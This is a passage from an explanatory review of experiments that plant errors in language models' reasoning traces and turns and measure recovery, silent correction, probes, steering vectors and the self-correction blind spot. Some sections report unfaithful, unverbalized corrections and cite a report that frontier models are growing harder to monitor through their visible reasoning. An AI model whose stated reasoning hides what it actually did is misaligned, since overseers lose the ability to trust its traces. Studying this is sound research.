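The false equation attributed to the author did less damage, probably because the correct equation stayed in the text beside it. It could still mislead a model in unexpected ways. In one problem, someone did 30 squats yesterday and adds 5 each day, and the planted remark was that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as growing and answered 60 instead of 45, though it did not adopt the false sum.

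The unit results are less informative. The altered value often equals the original, as when 160 minutes becomes 9,600 seconds. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions do not specify a unit. Some of the "errors" may therefore be acceptable answers in the wrong format.

Irrelevant additions were nearly harmless here, but irrelevant openings were among the most damaging in the work by Yang and colleagues. The results probably differ because the additions here were scattered through a correct partial solution, so the model always had the right line of reasoning to follow.

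The size estimates need some caution because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the Claude, Gemini and larger GPT models, and they did not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of size. The models' replies also refer to "the partial solution", which suggests that the altered text was in the user's message rather than in the model's own turn.

### A changed digit in a long multiplication

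A wrong result can also override correct working. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly got 159,973,388,714,262. They then changed the 388 in that result to 389 in R1's trace and presented the problem again with the altered trace.

R1 wrote out a new calculation, splitting the multiplication into seven parts and adding them one at a time. Every running total was right until the last line, where R1 had to add 38,697,082 to 159,973,350,017,180. That sum is the correct product, but R1 wrote the altered number instead. Doubao, a reasoning model from the Chinese company ByteDance, did much the same with a long addition. It worked out one digit as 9 but wrote 7 in the answer, because the altered trace had a 7 there.

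Cui and colleagues gave each model the altered trace as input, introduced by the words "Below is your previous thought," and the model then began a fresh trace rather than continuing the altered one. The altered trace came from R1, so this description was false for every other model. The experiment therefore measures how far a model defers to an earlier result that it is told is its own, not how well it repairs a trace in progress. Deference is arguably more surprising here, since the model was free to redo the reasoning from the start.

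Cui and colleagues score the models on an index from 0.5, for complete resistance, to 1, for complete adoption of the altered digits. On word problems with one changed digit and no warning, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1.00, so they adopted the wrong result every time. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, equivalent to adopting it about a third of the time, and o3-mini scored 0.50, so it never did. When the prompt said that the earlier reasoning contained errors, Kimi and Doubao still adopted the wrong result every time, R1 did so about two thirds of the time, and o3-mini's rate rose from zero to half.

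The rates come from only six word problems, and R1 gave no final answer on three of them. R1 could also stop without an answer when given back its own unaltered reasoning, so the altered digit was apparently not the cause. The ranking of the models is therefore very uncertain, but the printed calculations clearly show that the effect occurs.

Cui and colleagues always altered the results stated at the ends of calculations, so their experiment does not compare errors at different places in the trace. In the pure arithmetic problems, they varied the number of changed digits from one to six, and models generally resisted the errors better when more digits were wrong, presumably because a larger discrepancy is easier to notice. Deleting the self-reflection passages from the altered trace also helped models resist, possibly because a re-check that ends in the wrong number appears to confirm it.

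The models also tended to write markedly shorter traces than they did without help, and in some cases reasoning time fell by more than 60%. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on the supplied result and checked it only superficially. On the word problems, o3-mini instead took longer than usual, and it was also the most resistant.

### Harder problems and earlier steps

Difficulty also seems to matter, though the best evidence comes from non-reasoning models. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) mainly tested two such models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took solutions that had led to the right answer, altered one step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. They counted a wrong final answer as error propagation.

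For Gemma, the rate was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic subjects) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors propagated more often where the model was weaker. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of error stay the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

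The comparison across the three benchmarks confounds task with error type, because the GSM8K errors changed numbers or operators while the others were false claims in words. Jia and Mu therefore ran tests that matched the type of error. With numerical errors, propagation rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic task. With verbal errors, it rose from 6.5% to 18.6%.

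Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. That may be right overall, but the 64.5% depends on both. Numerical errors propagated only 18.9% of the time in a BIG-Bench Hard task on logical expressions and 16.2% in one on counting objects. In multistep arithmetic, every later step depends on the wrong number, so a model that continues the calculation will carry the error to the end. The size of the numerical change hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number did about as much damage as doubling it, whereas in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, models resisted larger changes more easily.

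The 3.9% propagation rate on GSM8K also looks suspiciously low. When Silver and colleagues planted errors designed to lead to a wrong answer, Gemma 2 27B, a larger model of the same generation, got only 12.1% of GSM8K problems right. Nearly four fifths of the GSM8K errors in Jia and Mu's experiment were swapped operators, such as a minus for a plus, which may do no harm if the correct result remains in the line. When Jia and Mu changed a number instead, 8.6% of the errors propagated. That is still far below the 64.5% for multistep arithmetic, but errors in GSM8K may propagate more often than the 3.9% suggests.

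The BIG-Bench Hard rate is probably too high, because the automatic method often failed to recognize right answers given as words or letters. Two people independently labelled a sample of the continuations without seeing the automatic labels. In a small random part of that sample, they found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, where the automatic method had found 44%. The three benchmarks stayed in the same order under the human labels, with 0% for GSM8K and 15% for MMLU.

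Early errors propagated more often than late ones. Across all three benchmarks, Gemma's propagation rate was 33.5% when the altered step came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. Much of this difference probably reflects the amount of work left. The rate was 19.7% with one or two steps remaining and 41.0% with nine or more. Among solutions with three or four steps remaining, the rates at the same three points were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady decline. The amount of work left could also confound von Recum and colleagues' results on early errors in reasoning models.

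Jia and Mu did include one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and its rates were much lower: 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. They attribute this to reinforcement learning that taught the model to verify its work. However, they altered the numbered solution that the model writes after its thinking section. The model had already reached the right answer in that section, which was left intact, so it could recover by following its own trace. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about errors inside a trace, and reinforcement learning is a doubtful explanation because DeepSeek made this model by distillation.

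### Why the recovery results seem to conflict

The experiments by Yang and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues differ in at least four ways.

| | Yang and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of planted text** | A short ramble, or 10% to 100% of a whole trace | One step or statement |
| **Writer of planted text** | Mostly R1-Distill models | Qwen 2.5 32B for the wrong steps |
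| **What comes before it in the trace** | Nothing | Part of the model's own correct trace |
| **Problems** | Whole test sets; for wrong solutions, only problems that the 1.5B model missed at least once in five tries | Only problems that every tested model had solved |

The best-tested factor is what comes before the planted text. Li and Goyal inserted their distractions at several points in the trace. Recovery was worst when the distraction came at the very start and substantially better when the model had first written a fifth of its own trace. Models do little reasoning in their opening lines and mostly restate the question, so Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement itself helped. They repeated the test, always keeping the model's first paragraph, and average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%.

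This probably explains much of the damage from irrelevant openings. A trace that starts in the middle of a discussion of photosynthesis doesn't state the real question, although the question is still in the user's message. It explains less about wrong solutions, which usually begin by stating the right question and still mislead the model. None of these studies tested whether putting correct reasoning before a complete wrong solution would help.

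Von Recum and colleagues emphasize who wrote the text. They call the other design less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. Yet authorship alone seemed to matter little in their swap test. Li and Goyal's distractions came from the same model that had to recover from them, and many models still failed. All of these traces came from reasoning models, so style could still have a larger effect.

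The evidence on the effect of length is partial. Yang and colleagues found that misdirecting traces did the most damage at full length, and that smaller models recovered better from shorter irrelevant text. But a full-length trace usually also contains a finished answer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. A model that has just read "Final Answer" in its own thinking may just close the section and repeat the answer. This could explain the heavy losses with wrong solutions, but it is an inference, because Yang and colleagues never shortened those solutions.

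Short text can also seriously disrupt a model's reasoning if it changes the subject. Von Recum and colleagues found that one unrelated sentence derailed EXAONE-Deep-32B. The two studies agree on this point, and part of their apparent conflict comes from comparing one team's irrelevant text with the other's mathematical errors.

The choice of problems almost certainly contributes, since one study removed easy problems and the other removed hard ones. For wrong solutions, Yang and colleagues removed the questions that a 1.5B model answered reliably, leaving 146 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Von Recum and colleagues removed every problem that the same model failed. Li and Goyal found that easy problems do not guarantee recovery, since models often failed even on questions that all 15 had solved every time. Their results also suggest that difficulty matters. When they chose questions separately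 for each model, requiring only that the model had solved them, recovery fell from 79.7% to 62.6% for QwQ-32B and from 60.6% to 38.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Some of that drop may occur because the models do not always answer these questions correctly even without a planted error.

These tests used irrelevant text, so the explanation is less certain for wrong mathematics. A direct test would cut one wrong solution at several points after its first error and place each piece both at the start of a trace and after correct reasoning, using the same problems and models throughout.

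## When the final answer is right, was the error noticed?

A correct final answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model noticed the error. Only an explicit correction clearly shows that it did. In a silent recovery, the model may have corrected the error without comment, or it may have solved the whole problem again. In one experiment on grade-school problems, three distilled reasoning models gave the right answer more than half the time after traces that had stayed wrong to the end.

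### Open and silent repairs by GPT-4

Researchers were already trying to separate these cases shortly before reasoning models appeared. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed a number in a model's correct solution to a word problem, cut the text there and had the same model continue. Three annotators then labelled the continuations by hand. With GPT-4, a non-reasoning model, the experimenters compared three types of error:

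- A copying error changes a number that the question or the earlier text already gives correctly. For example, a farm's yield of 5 tons an acre becomes 7.
- A calculation error changes a new result where it first appears, so that 60 ÷ 4 becomes 16.
- A propagated calculation error changes the result both where it first appears and where the solution repeats it.

The table shows how often GPT-4 recovered on GSM8K, as a percentage of all continuations.

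| Planted error | All recoveries | "Faithful" | "Unfaithful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.0 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Calculation | 78.6 | 51.8 | 26.8 |
| Propagated calculation | 26.4 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The order makes sense because the right number is still in the text after a copying error, while a propagated error appears twice, and the repetition makes it seem correct. The order was the same on the other three sets of problems, both for all recoveries and for faithful ones.

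"Faithful" here includes explicit corrections as well as continuations that redo the calculation or state the right value immediately after the error without mentioning it. The 58.1% is therefore an upper limit on how often GPT-4 explicitly corrected a copying error.

One of the printed solutions contains a partial silent repair. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The planted error gave Samantha $123 instead of $125. GPT-4 used the $123 to calculate that Daisy had $173, but used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum, so its total was $398 instead of $400. GPT-4 clearly could produce the right number, but it is hard to call this noticing the error.

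Models with similar recovery rates can also differ greatly in how often they acknowledge the error. When the planted error added 1 to a number in a GSM8K solution, GPT-4 recovered 79% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 68%. The annotators counted 51% of GPT-4's continuations as faithful recoveries, but only 3% of Claude's.

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries have distinct mechanisms, because the same change affects them differently. When the planted error added 101 instead of 1, GPT-4's faithful recoveries rose from 51% to 81% and its unfaithful ones fell from 28% to 17%. A single mechanism could also explain this, if a model is more likely to comment on an error it registers strongly. Claude's results fit that explanation less well, because its unfaithful recoveries rose from 65% to 88% while its faithful ones stayed below 3%. Whether a model comments on an error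 may depend partly on habit.

### Right answers after wrong traces

Phan and colleagues found a more extreme form of silent recovery. They planted arithmetic errors written by GPT-5 in the traces of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and three R1 distills with 8B, 14B and 32B parameters.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted line was "3 + 4 = 6". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B subtracted 6 from 16, concluded that Janet makes $20, and closed its thinking section. In the answer section, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, found that 9 eggs were left, and gave the correct answer of $18 without mentioning the earlier $20.

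The R1 distills gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases and 41% to 59% of the MATH-500 cases. On GSM8K, their traces reached the right conclusion less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace much more often on GSM8K, in 42.7% of cases, and did so in 81.9% of cases on MATH-500. It gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 20.1% of the GSM8K cases. For MATH-500, the paper reports this figure as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

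Phan and colleagues call the recoveries within the trace explicit corrections, but their automatic grader only compared the trace's conclusion with the correct answer. It would also have counted a trace that replaced the 6 with a 7 without mentioning the error. The true rates of explicit correction could therefore be lower than these figures for both Qwen3-4B and the R1 distills.

### Did the models correct the error or start again?

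Phan and colleagues believe that the models detect the error internally and correct it without putting this into words. They consider two other explanations. The models might remember the answers to well-known test problems, or they might ignore the trace and solve the problem from scratch in the answer section.

To test for memory, they had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. For example, Janet's eggs became oranges that Carlos sells, and the answer changed. To test the second explanation, they hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty trace to work from. They also made the answer section begin with "Based on my thinking above". In a further variant, they closed the thinking section immediately after the planted error. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K cases in which a right answer followed a trace that did not correct the error.

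| Model | Original test | Rewritten problems | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" | Thinking closed at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |

The rewritten problems are convincing evidence against memory, since the models could not have seen the new answers and still recovered often.

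The evidence against a fresh solution is much weaker. Even with the question hidden, the faulty trace still contains its information: Janet collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and charges $2. In its printed answer, the 32B model takes these numbers from the trace and redoes all the arithmetic. This shows that the model read the trace, but it could have added 3 and 4 correctly itself without noticing that 3 + 4 = 6 was wrong.

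Requiring the phrase "Based on my thinking above" doesn't settle whether the model noticed the error either. After the phrase, the 32B model again worked through the problem from the beginning and reached $18, although its thinking had ended at $20. The phrase did lower recovery in every model, and the 32B model's rate on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 32.2%. One would expect this drop if many of the recoveries depended on ignoring the trace.

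Closing the thinking section early also favours a fresh solution, with less faulty reasoning for the model to copy. Qwen3-4B was right 80.5% of the time when it had to answer straight after the error, but only about 63% of the time when it could go on thinking, counting right answers it reached within the trace.

Phan and colleagues do not report how often the 32B model solves GSM8K problems with an empty trace. If it gets about 80% of them right without any thinking, solving the problems from scratch would be enough to explain its results.

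### The "critique vector"

Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. For 1,000 GSM8K training questions, the researchers compared two runs that both ended in the right answer, one with a correct trace and one with a planted error and a wrong trace. They averaged the activations over the words of the final answer and took the difference:

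critique vector = average of (activations after a wrong trace − activations after a correct trace)

In Qwen3-4B, the vector makes words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" more likely. In the 32B distill, the words it makes more likely include "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". A simple classifier trained on the activations (a probe) could distinguish the two kinds of run almost perfectly.

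The recovered runs differ from the others in containing both a correction and a faulty trace, so the probe might be responding to the faulty trace. To check this, Phan and colleagues applied the probe to runs in which both the trace and the answer were wrong. It labelled between 64% and 68% of these failures as recoveries, compared with at least 98% of the real recoveries. The researchers take this as support for their view because the figure for failures is close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a probe that had detected the recovery mechanism should label almost none of the failures as recoveries, so this one seems to respond at least partly to the faulty trace.

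A new probe, trained only on runs with faulty traces, separated recoveries from failures fairly well. This is better evidence of detection, but the activations still come from the words of the answer. By then, the model has either contradicted its trace or repeated it, so the probe may be picking up the contradiction after it happens. Activations from the end of the trace, before the answer begins, would be a better test of detection.

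The researchers then steered the models by adding the vector to their activations or subtracting it. On the GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when they added the vector and fell to just above 50% when they subtracted it. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the planted error was 5 × 8 = 30. Without steering, the 32B distill calculated that Bailey started with $70, checked that 70 + 30 = 100, and wrote that the answer was correct. With the vector added, it wrote that 5 × 8 is actually 40 and changed the answer to $60.

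Adding the vector also helped the models find errors in other solutions. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the earliest wrong paragraph in a mathematical solution, it raised accuracy by about 2 points in each of the four models. Subtracting it lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 4.2 points. Using the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" instead had small and inconsistent effects.

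The vector is therefore related to checking, but steering does not show that it produces the silent recoveries. The researchers applied it to every token, including those in the trace, so some of the improvement may come from open corrections like the one in Bailey's problem. Subtracting the vector only in the answer section would be more informative. If the 32B distill then answered $20 for Janet's eggs, its silent recovery would appear to depend on the vector.

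Phan and colleagues also report gains on unaltered problems, but these are hard to interpret because Qwen3-4B's ordinary GSM8K accuracy is 57.7% in their steering results and 96% in another table in the same paper.

### How much depends on the judge

The count of silent recoveries also depends on what the human or model judge counts as a correction. Jia and Mu altered single steps in Gemma-2-9B's solutions and used Claude Haiku to judge many of the continuations. On GSM8K, they classified 94.5% of all continuations as silent recovery and 1.6% as self-correction. On MMLU, the figures were 41.5% and 36.3%.

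They then had the judge reclassify all 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, using four versions of the instructions. The share classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, even though the texts were the same each time.

Much of the disagreement concerns continuations that use the right value without mentioning the wrong one. In one example, the planted step evaluated "not(True)" as True. Gemma used the correct value, False, to work out the rest of the logical expression and never commented on the error. The original instructions told the judge to treat such cases as self-correction, but under the strictest definition of correction they count as silent.

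The two annotators who checked the error-propagation labels found the distinction easier to make. They counted a recovery as a correction only if the text showed that the model had noticed the error, and they agreed on 97.4% of the 500 continuations in their sample. They judged 86 of the 119 continuations that Jia and Mu had originally labelled as self-correction to be silent. The instructions that had produced the 89.2% gave the closest match to the annotators' labels, at 84%, against 63% for the original instructions. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary ones. Most of Gemma's recoveries were probably silent.

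Gemma might detect an error internally even when its continuation is silent about it, so Jia and Mu trained probes on the model's activations around the planted step. One probe distinguished silent recoveries from other outcomes with 79.4% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing "silent". Much of that advantage depended on the judge's labels. On 198 continuations with human labels, the probe scored 66.7%, and always guessing "silent" scored 60.6%.

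An earlier probe had reached 99.9%, but it was trained on keyword-based labels that were closely tied to the type of planted error. It was recognizing the type of error rather than what Gemma did about it.

Steering had little effect on Gemma. Jia and Mu added the direction that their probe associated with error propagation, at various strengths, but this never turned a silent recovery into a wrong answer and rarely corrected a wrong answer. Combining eight directions had more effect, changing the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation at the strongest setting. Phan and colleagues had more success, but they used reasoning models and derived their vector differently. Neither team tried both methods on the same model.

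The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A trace that shows no correction may therefore become weaker evidence that the model made none.

### Does doubt cause recovery?

Reasoning models often express doubt after someone alters their traces. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model examine the 20 sentences after each change and label those that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most changes, especially planted errors, noise and unrelated text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

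A model can express doubt without having detected an error, although Von Recum and colleagues call doubt a central recovery mechanism. When the experimenters inserted a correct step written by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B began its reply with "Wait, actually, that's correct". It may have been reacting to an unfamiliar style. Doubt was also only slightly more common in traces that ended in the right answer than in traces that did not.

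A model can express doubt and check its work but still miss the error. In another variant of their test, Phan and colleagues added "Wait" to the trace of Janet's egg problem. The 32B distill then wrote that something didn't seem right, double-checked, and repeated that 16 − 6 = 10 and that Janet makes $20. It gave the correct $18 only in the answer section.

The main evidence that doubt matters comes from paraphrasing. When Qwen 2.5 32B rewrote the trace so far, keeping its meaning, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to 6.8%. The reasoning models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. QwQ Preview failed similarly on textbook-style openings.

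But a paraphrase changes more than the expressions of doubt. It can also alter sentence length, layout and tone, any of which might affect what the model does next. Traces from three of the R1 distills became about 60% shorter, while those from Llama-Nemotron-8B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus more than tripled in length, so models stopping too soon cannot fully explain the lost accuracy.

Von Recum and colleagues came closer to a causal test by adding "Wait" immediately after each change in the logic puzzles. This raised the share of problems solved by 7 to 21 percentage points after an unrelated train of thought, depending on where in the trace it came, but by about 1 point or less after a wrong step or a false fact. Doubt may still matter for planted errors, because most models were already close to the maximum score and many would have written "Wait" anyway.

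Removing expressions of doubt would reveal more than adding them. Experimenters could plant errors in problems where recovery is uncertain, discard any sentence expressing doubt that the model writes next, and have it write another. They would need to do the same after inserting a correct step, because discarding sentences might itself lower accuracy. If accuracy fell more after the wrong step, that would be good evidence that doubt helps cause recovery. If the models recovered just as often without expressing doubt, the doubt would look more like a by-product.

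## Do models correct errors in others' text more readily than in their own?

Non-reasoning models correct errors in others' text more readily than in their own, often by a wide margin, while most reasoning models show little or no difference. The main evidence is Self-Correction Bench, in which Tsui tests models with the same error in the user's message and in the model's own turn. Across 14 open-weight non-reasoning models, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own turn. This gap is hard to interpret because moving the error changes more than who appears to have written it.

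### One error in two places

In the user-turn version, the user's message contains a question followed by a wrong answer or a faulty solution, and the model replies in a new turn. In the own-turn version, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues from faulty text placed at the start of its own turn. The wording is the same in both versions. Neither asks the model to look for mistakes, because Tsui wanted to keep the two prompts as similar as possible.

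The self-correction blind spot compares the two results:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer. If accuracy is 0.363 with the error in the model's own turn and 0.556 with the error in the user's, the blind spot is 1 − 0.363 ÷ 0.556 = 0.347, so accuracy is about 35% lower when the error is in the model's own turn. A value of 0 means accuracy is the same in both cases, and a negative value means the model does better when the error is in its own turn.

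The errors come from three datasets:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with simple wrong answers, such as a number that is off by one. Answering 3 to 1 + 1 is an error of this kind.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school word problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote a correct solution with one mistake at a chosen step, and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the faulty reasoning to check that it led to a wrong answer. Changing 1.2 to 1.5 in Eliza's overtime problem would be a similar error.
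- PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to harder problems, with errors that language models made without any prompting.

One problem in PRM800K-SC asks how many ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and an Independent can sit around a circular table if each party sits together. The solution correctly finds 2 ways to arrange the three groups. It then counts 5!/2 = 60 ways to order the Democrats and 60 for the Republicans, which gives 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200. Five people can sit side by side in 5! = 120 orders, so the right answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. The error arose naturally, but in another model's output, so here too the tested model continues from text it did not write.

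Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded 238 of them as well, all three agreed on 95.0%, so the choice of grader probably matters little.

### The gap in non-reasoning models

The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 non-reasoning models, as a percentage. The last column applies the formula to these averages.

| Dataset | Error in user's turn | Error in own turn | Blind spot |
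|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 0.79 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 0.68 |

Individual models' scores varied very widely around the SCLI5 average. When the error was in its own turn, Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer in 97.6% of cases. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their thinking mode off, did so in only 0.4%, or one question out of 286. Some models, including Qwen3-32B, often wrote nothing after the faulty text, which Tsui counts as a failure.

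Tsui first released the paper in July 2025 and has since revised it heavily without changing the 64.5% average. The latest version adds two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku with a blind spot of 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 41.4%. Sonnet 4 has an optional reasoning mode, but Anthropic did not allow prefilling with that mode on, so its figure belongs with the non-reasoning results. The new version also tests logical deduction and object tracking on problems from BIG-Bench Mistake, where the average blind spot was 62.8%. The gap therefore also appears outside mathematics and in closed models.

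The percentage for each model is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. These are some of the results on PRM800K-SC, with blind spots calculated from the accuracies.

| Non-reasoning model | User's turn (%) | Own turn (%) | Difference (points) | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 11.3 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.0 | 45.5 | 25.5 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 30.0 | 0.39 |
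| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 45.8 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4 | 71.4 | 9.2 | 62.2 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 75.4 | 8.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 0.97 |

Llama 3.3 has the smallest blind spot here, yet it recovers from about half as many errors in its own turn as DeepSeek V3. Its blind spot is small mainly because it also does badly when the error is in the user's message. Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same blind spot, although Qwen3-32B loses 67 points when the error is in its own turn instead of the user's message, and Llama 3.1 8B loses only 16. A model that never corrects an error in the user's message has a blind spot of 0 by definition, the same as a model that corrects every error in both places.

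The main finding still holds, because every model in the table does worse when the error is in its own turn. But the blind spot is a poor way to rank models unless the two accuracies are reported with it.

### Reasoning models

Tsui found that most reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. The next table compares each reasoning model with its non-reasoning counterpart. It shows accuracy when the error is in the model's own turn, averaged over the three datasets. For Qwen3, the two are the same model with thinking mode on and off.

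| Non-reasoning → reasoning | Non-reasoning (%) | Reasoning (%) | Highest possible blind spot of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → R1-0528 | 57.8 | 90.8 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 → Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.7 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B, off → on | 12.1 | 84.3 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, off → on | 10.2 | 84.5 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 4.6 | 89.4 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, off → on | 33.5 | 87.6 | 0.12 |

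The last column follows from the fact that accuracy with the error in the user's turn cannot exceed 100%. A model that gets 90.8% with the error in its own turn can therefore have an average blind spot of at most 9.2%.

This ceiling is useful because the test may understate the blind spot in reasoning models. Tsui limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that writes long traces. A reasoning model that works through the whole problem in response to a user's error could run out of tokens before it answers. That would lower its user-turn accuracy and make the blind spot look smaller, or even negative.

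The token limit can affect the measured blind spot, as it did for the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3. When Tsui raised the limit to 4,096 tokens on PRM800K-SC, the model's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% on errors in the user's turn but only from 47.5% to 50.9% on errors in its own, so the blind spot grew from 0.39 to 0.46. Across all 14 non-reasoning models, the longer limit made little difference, and the average blind spot on this dataset works out to 68.5% with the short limit and 68.9% with the long one. For reasoning models, the conclusion that most of the gap disappears is more reliable than the exact values, especially the negative ones.

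The Qwen3 results are the most persuasive, because turning on the thinking mode does not give the model any new knowledge. Qwen3-32B corrects almost none of the errors in its own turn with the mode off, but nearly nine in ten with it on. Its training in reasoning apparently does not prevent a large blind spot when the mode is off.

One exception is the 8B model distilled from R1, which had a blind spot of 0.49 on SCLI5. Its success rate fell by about half when a trivial error was moved into its own turn, slightly worse than the non-reasoning average on the same questions. The reasoning group in the first version of Tsui's paper also includes two Gemma 3 chat models, which do not write a separate trace, so the group's results do not reflect reasoning models alone.

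### Could the models have corrected their own errors?

Tsui concludes that if a model corrects an error in the user's message but not the same error in its own turn, it must have the necessary knowledge and have failed to use it. Tsui calls this an activation failure. In the abstract presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Tsui described the evidence as "suggesting" that the capability exists, but in the latest version Tsui wrote "proving" instead.

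A model that answers correctly after a user's faulty solution may not have corrected the error. A new turn prompts the model to answer the question, so it could solve the problem from the start without examining the faulty solution, and it would get the same score because only the final answer counts. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy averaged 88.1% when the error was in the user's turn, which is about what such models achieve with no error at all. The five non-reasoning models that Silver and colleagues tested scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered GSM8K problems.

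Some replies clearly reacted to the error. On GSM8K-SC, correction markers such as "But" and "No" were 179.5% more common when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in the model's own. Tsui's grader also recorded whether each reply correctly criticized the user's solution, which would be a more direct measure, but the blind spot calculation does not include it.

How much this matters depends on the problem. A model that answers 2 to 1 + 1 surely has the knowledge to reject 3, so the inference is safe for SCLI5. In the seating problem, a model might reach 28,800 by its own method and still be unable to find what is wrong with the 60. Results on Tyen and colleagues' benchmark, discussed earlier, showed that a model can be able to solve a problem but unable to locate a mistake in someone else's solution.

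One complication is that the model can stop without adding anything in the own-turn version, whereas it has to write something when the error is in the user's message. "The answer is 3." is a complete reply, and chat models learn from many examples to end their turn after one. The empty replies suggest that stopping accounts for part of the gap, and Tsui found a much larger blind spot when the planted text already included a final answer.

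The main results on the two harder datasets use text that breaks off before the formal answer, because Tsui thinks models backtrack more often at that point. Stopping can still affect these results. For example, the seating solution already ends with a total of 7,200 ways, so the model has little left to do except repeat it.

A habit of ending finished replies is a much more ordinary explanation for the gap than an inability to see one's own mistakes. On Tsui's account, stopping after a wrong answer is still a failure to use available knowledge, and the user gets a wrong answer whatever the reason. If the main problem is stopping rather than an inability to see mistakes, the gap should shrink when the planted text breaks off early in a solution, where the model has to continue. Tsui's comparison of text before and after a final answer gives some support to this prediction but does not test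 earlier positions.

The strongest support for Tsui's inference is that adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn removed most of the gap. Non-reasoning models can evidently correct many of these errors in their own turn. However, "Wait" is also a hint that something may be wrong, and the user-turn version contains no such hint.

Tsui tried to rule out other explanations. The conclusion held with the longer token limit and also at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random. Models that did badly on one dataset also tended to do badly on the others, including the trivial one, which a lack of mathematical knowledge does not easily explain.

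### Role, position and authorship

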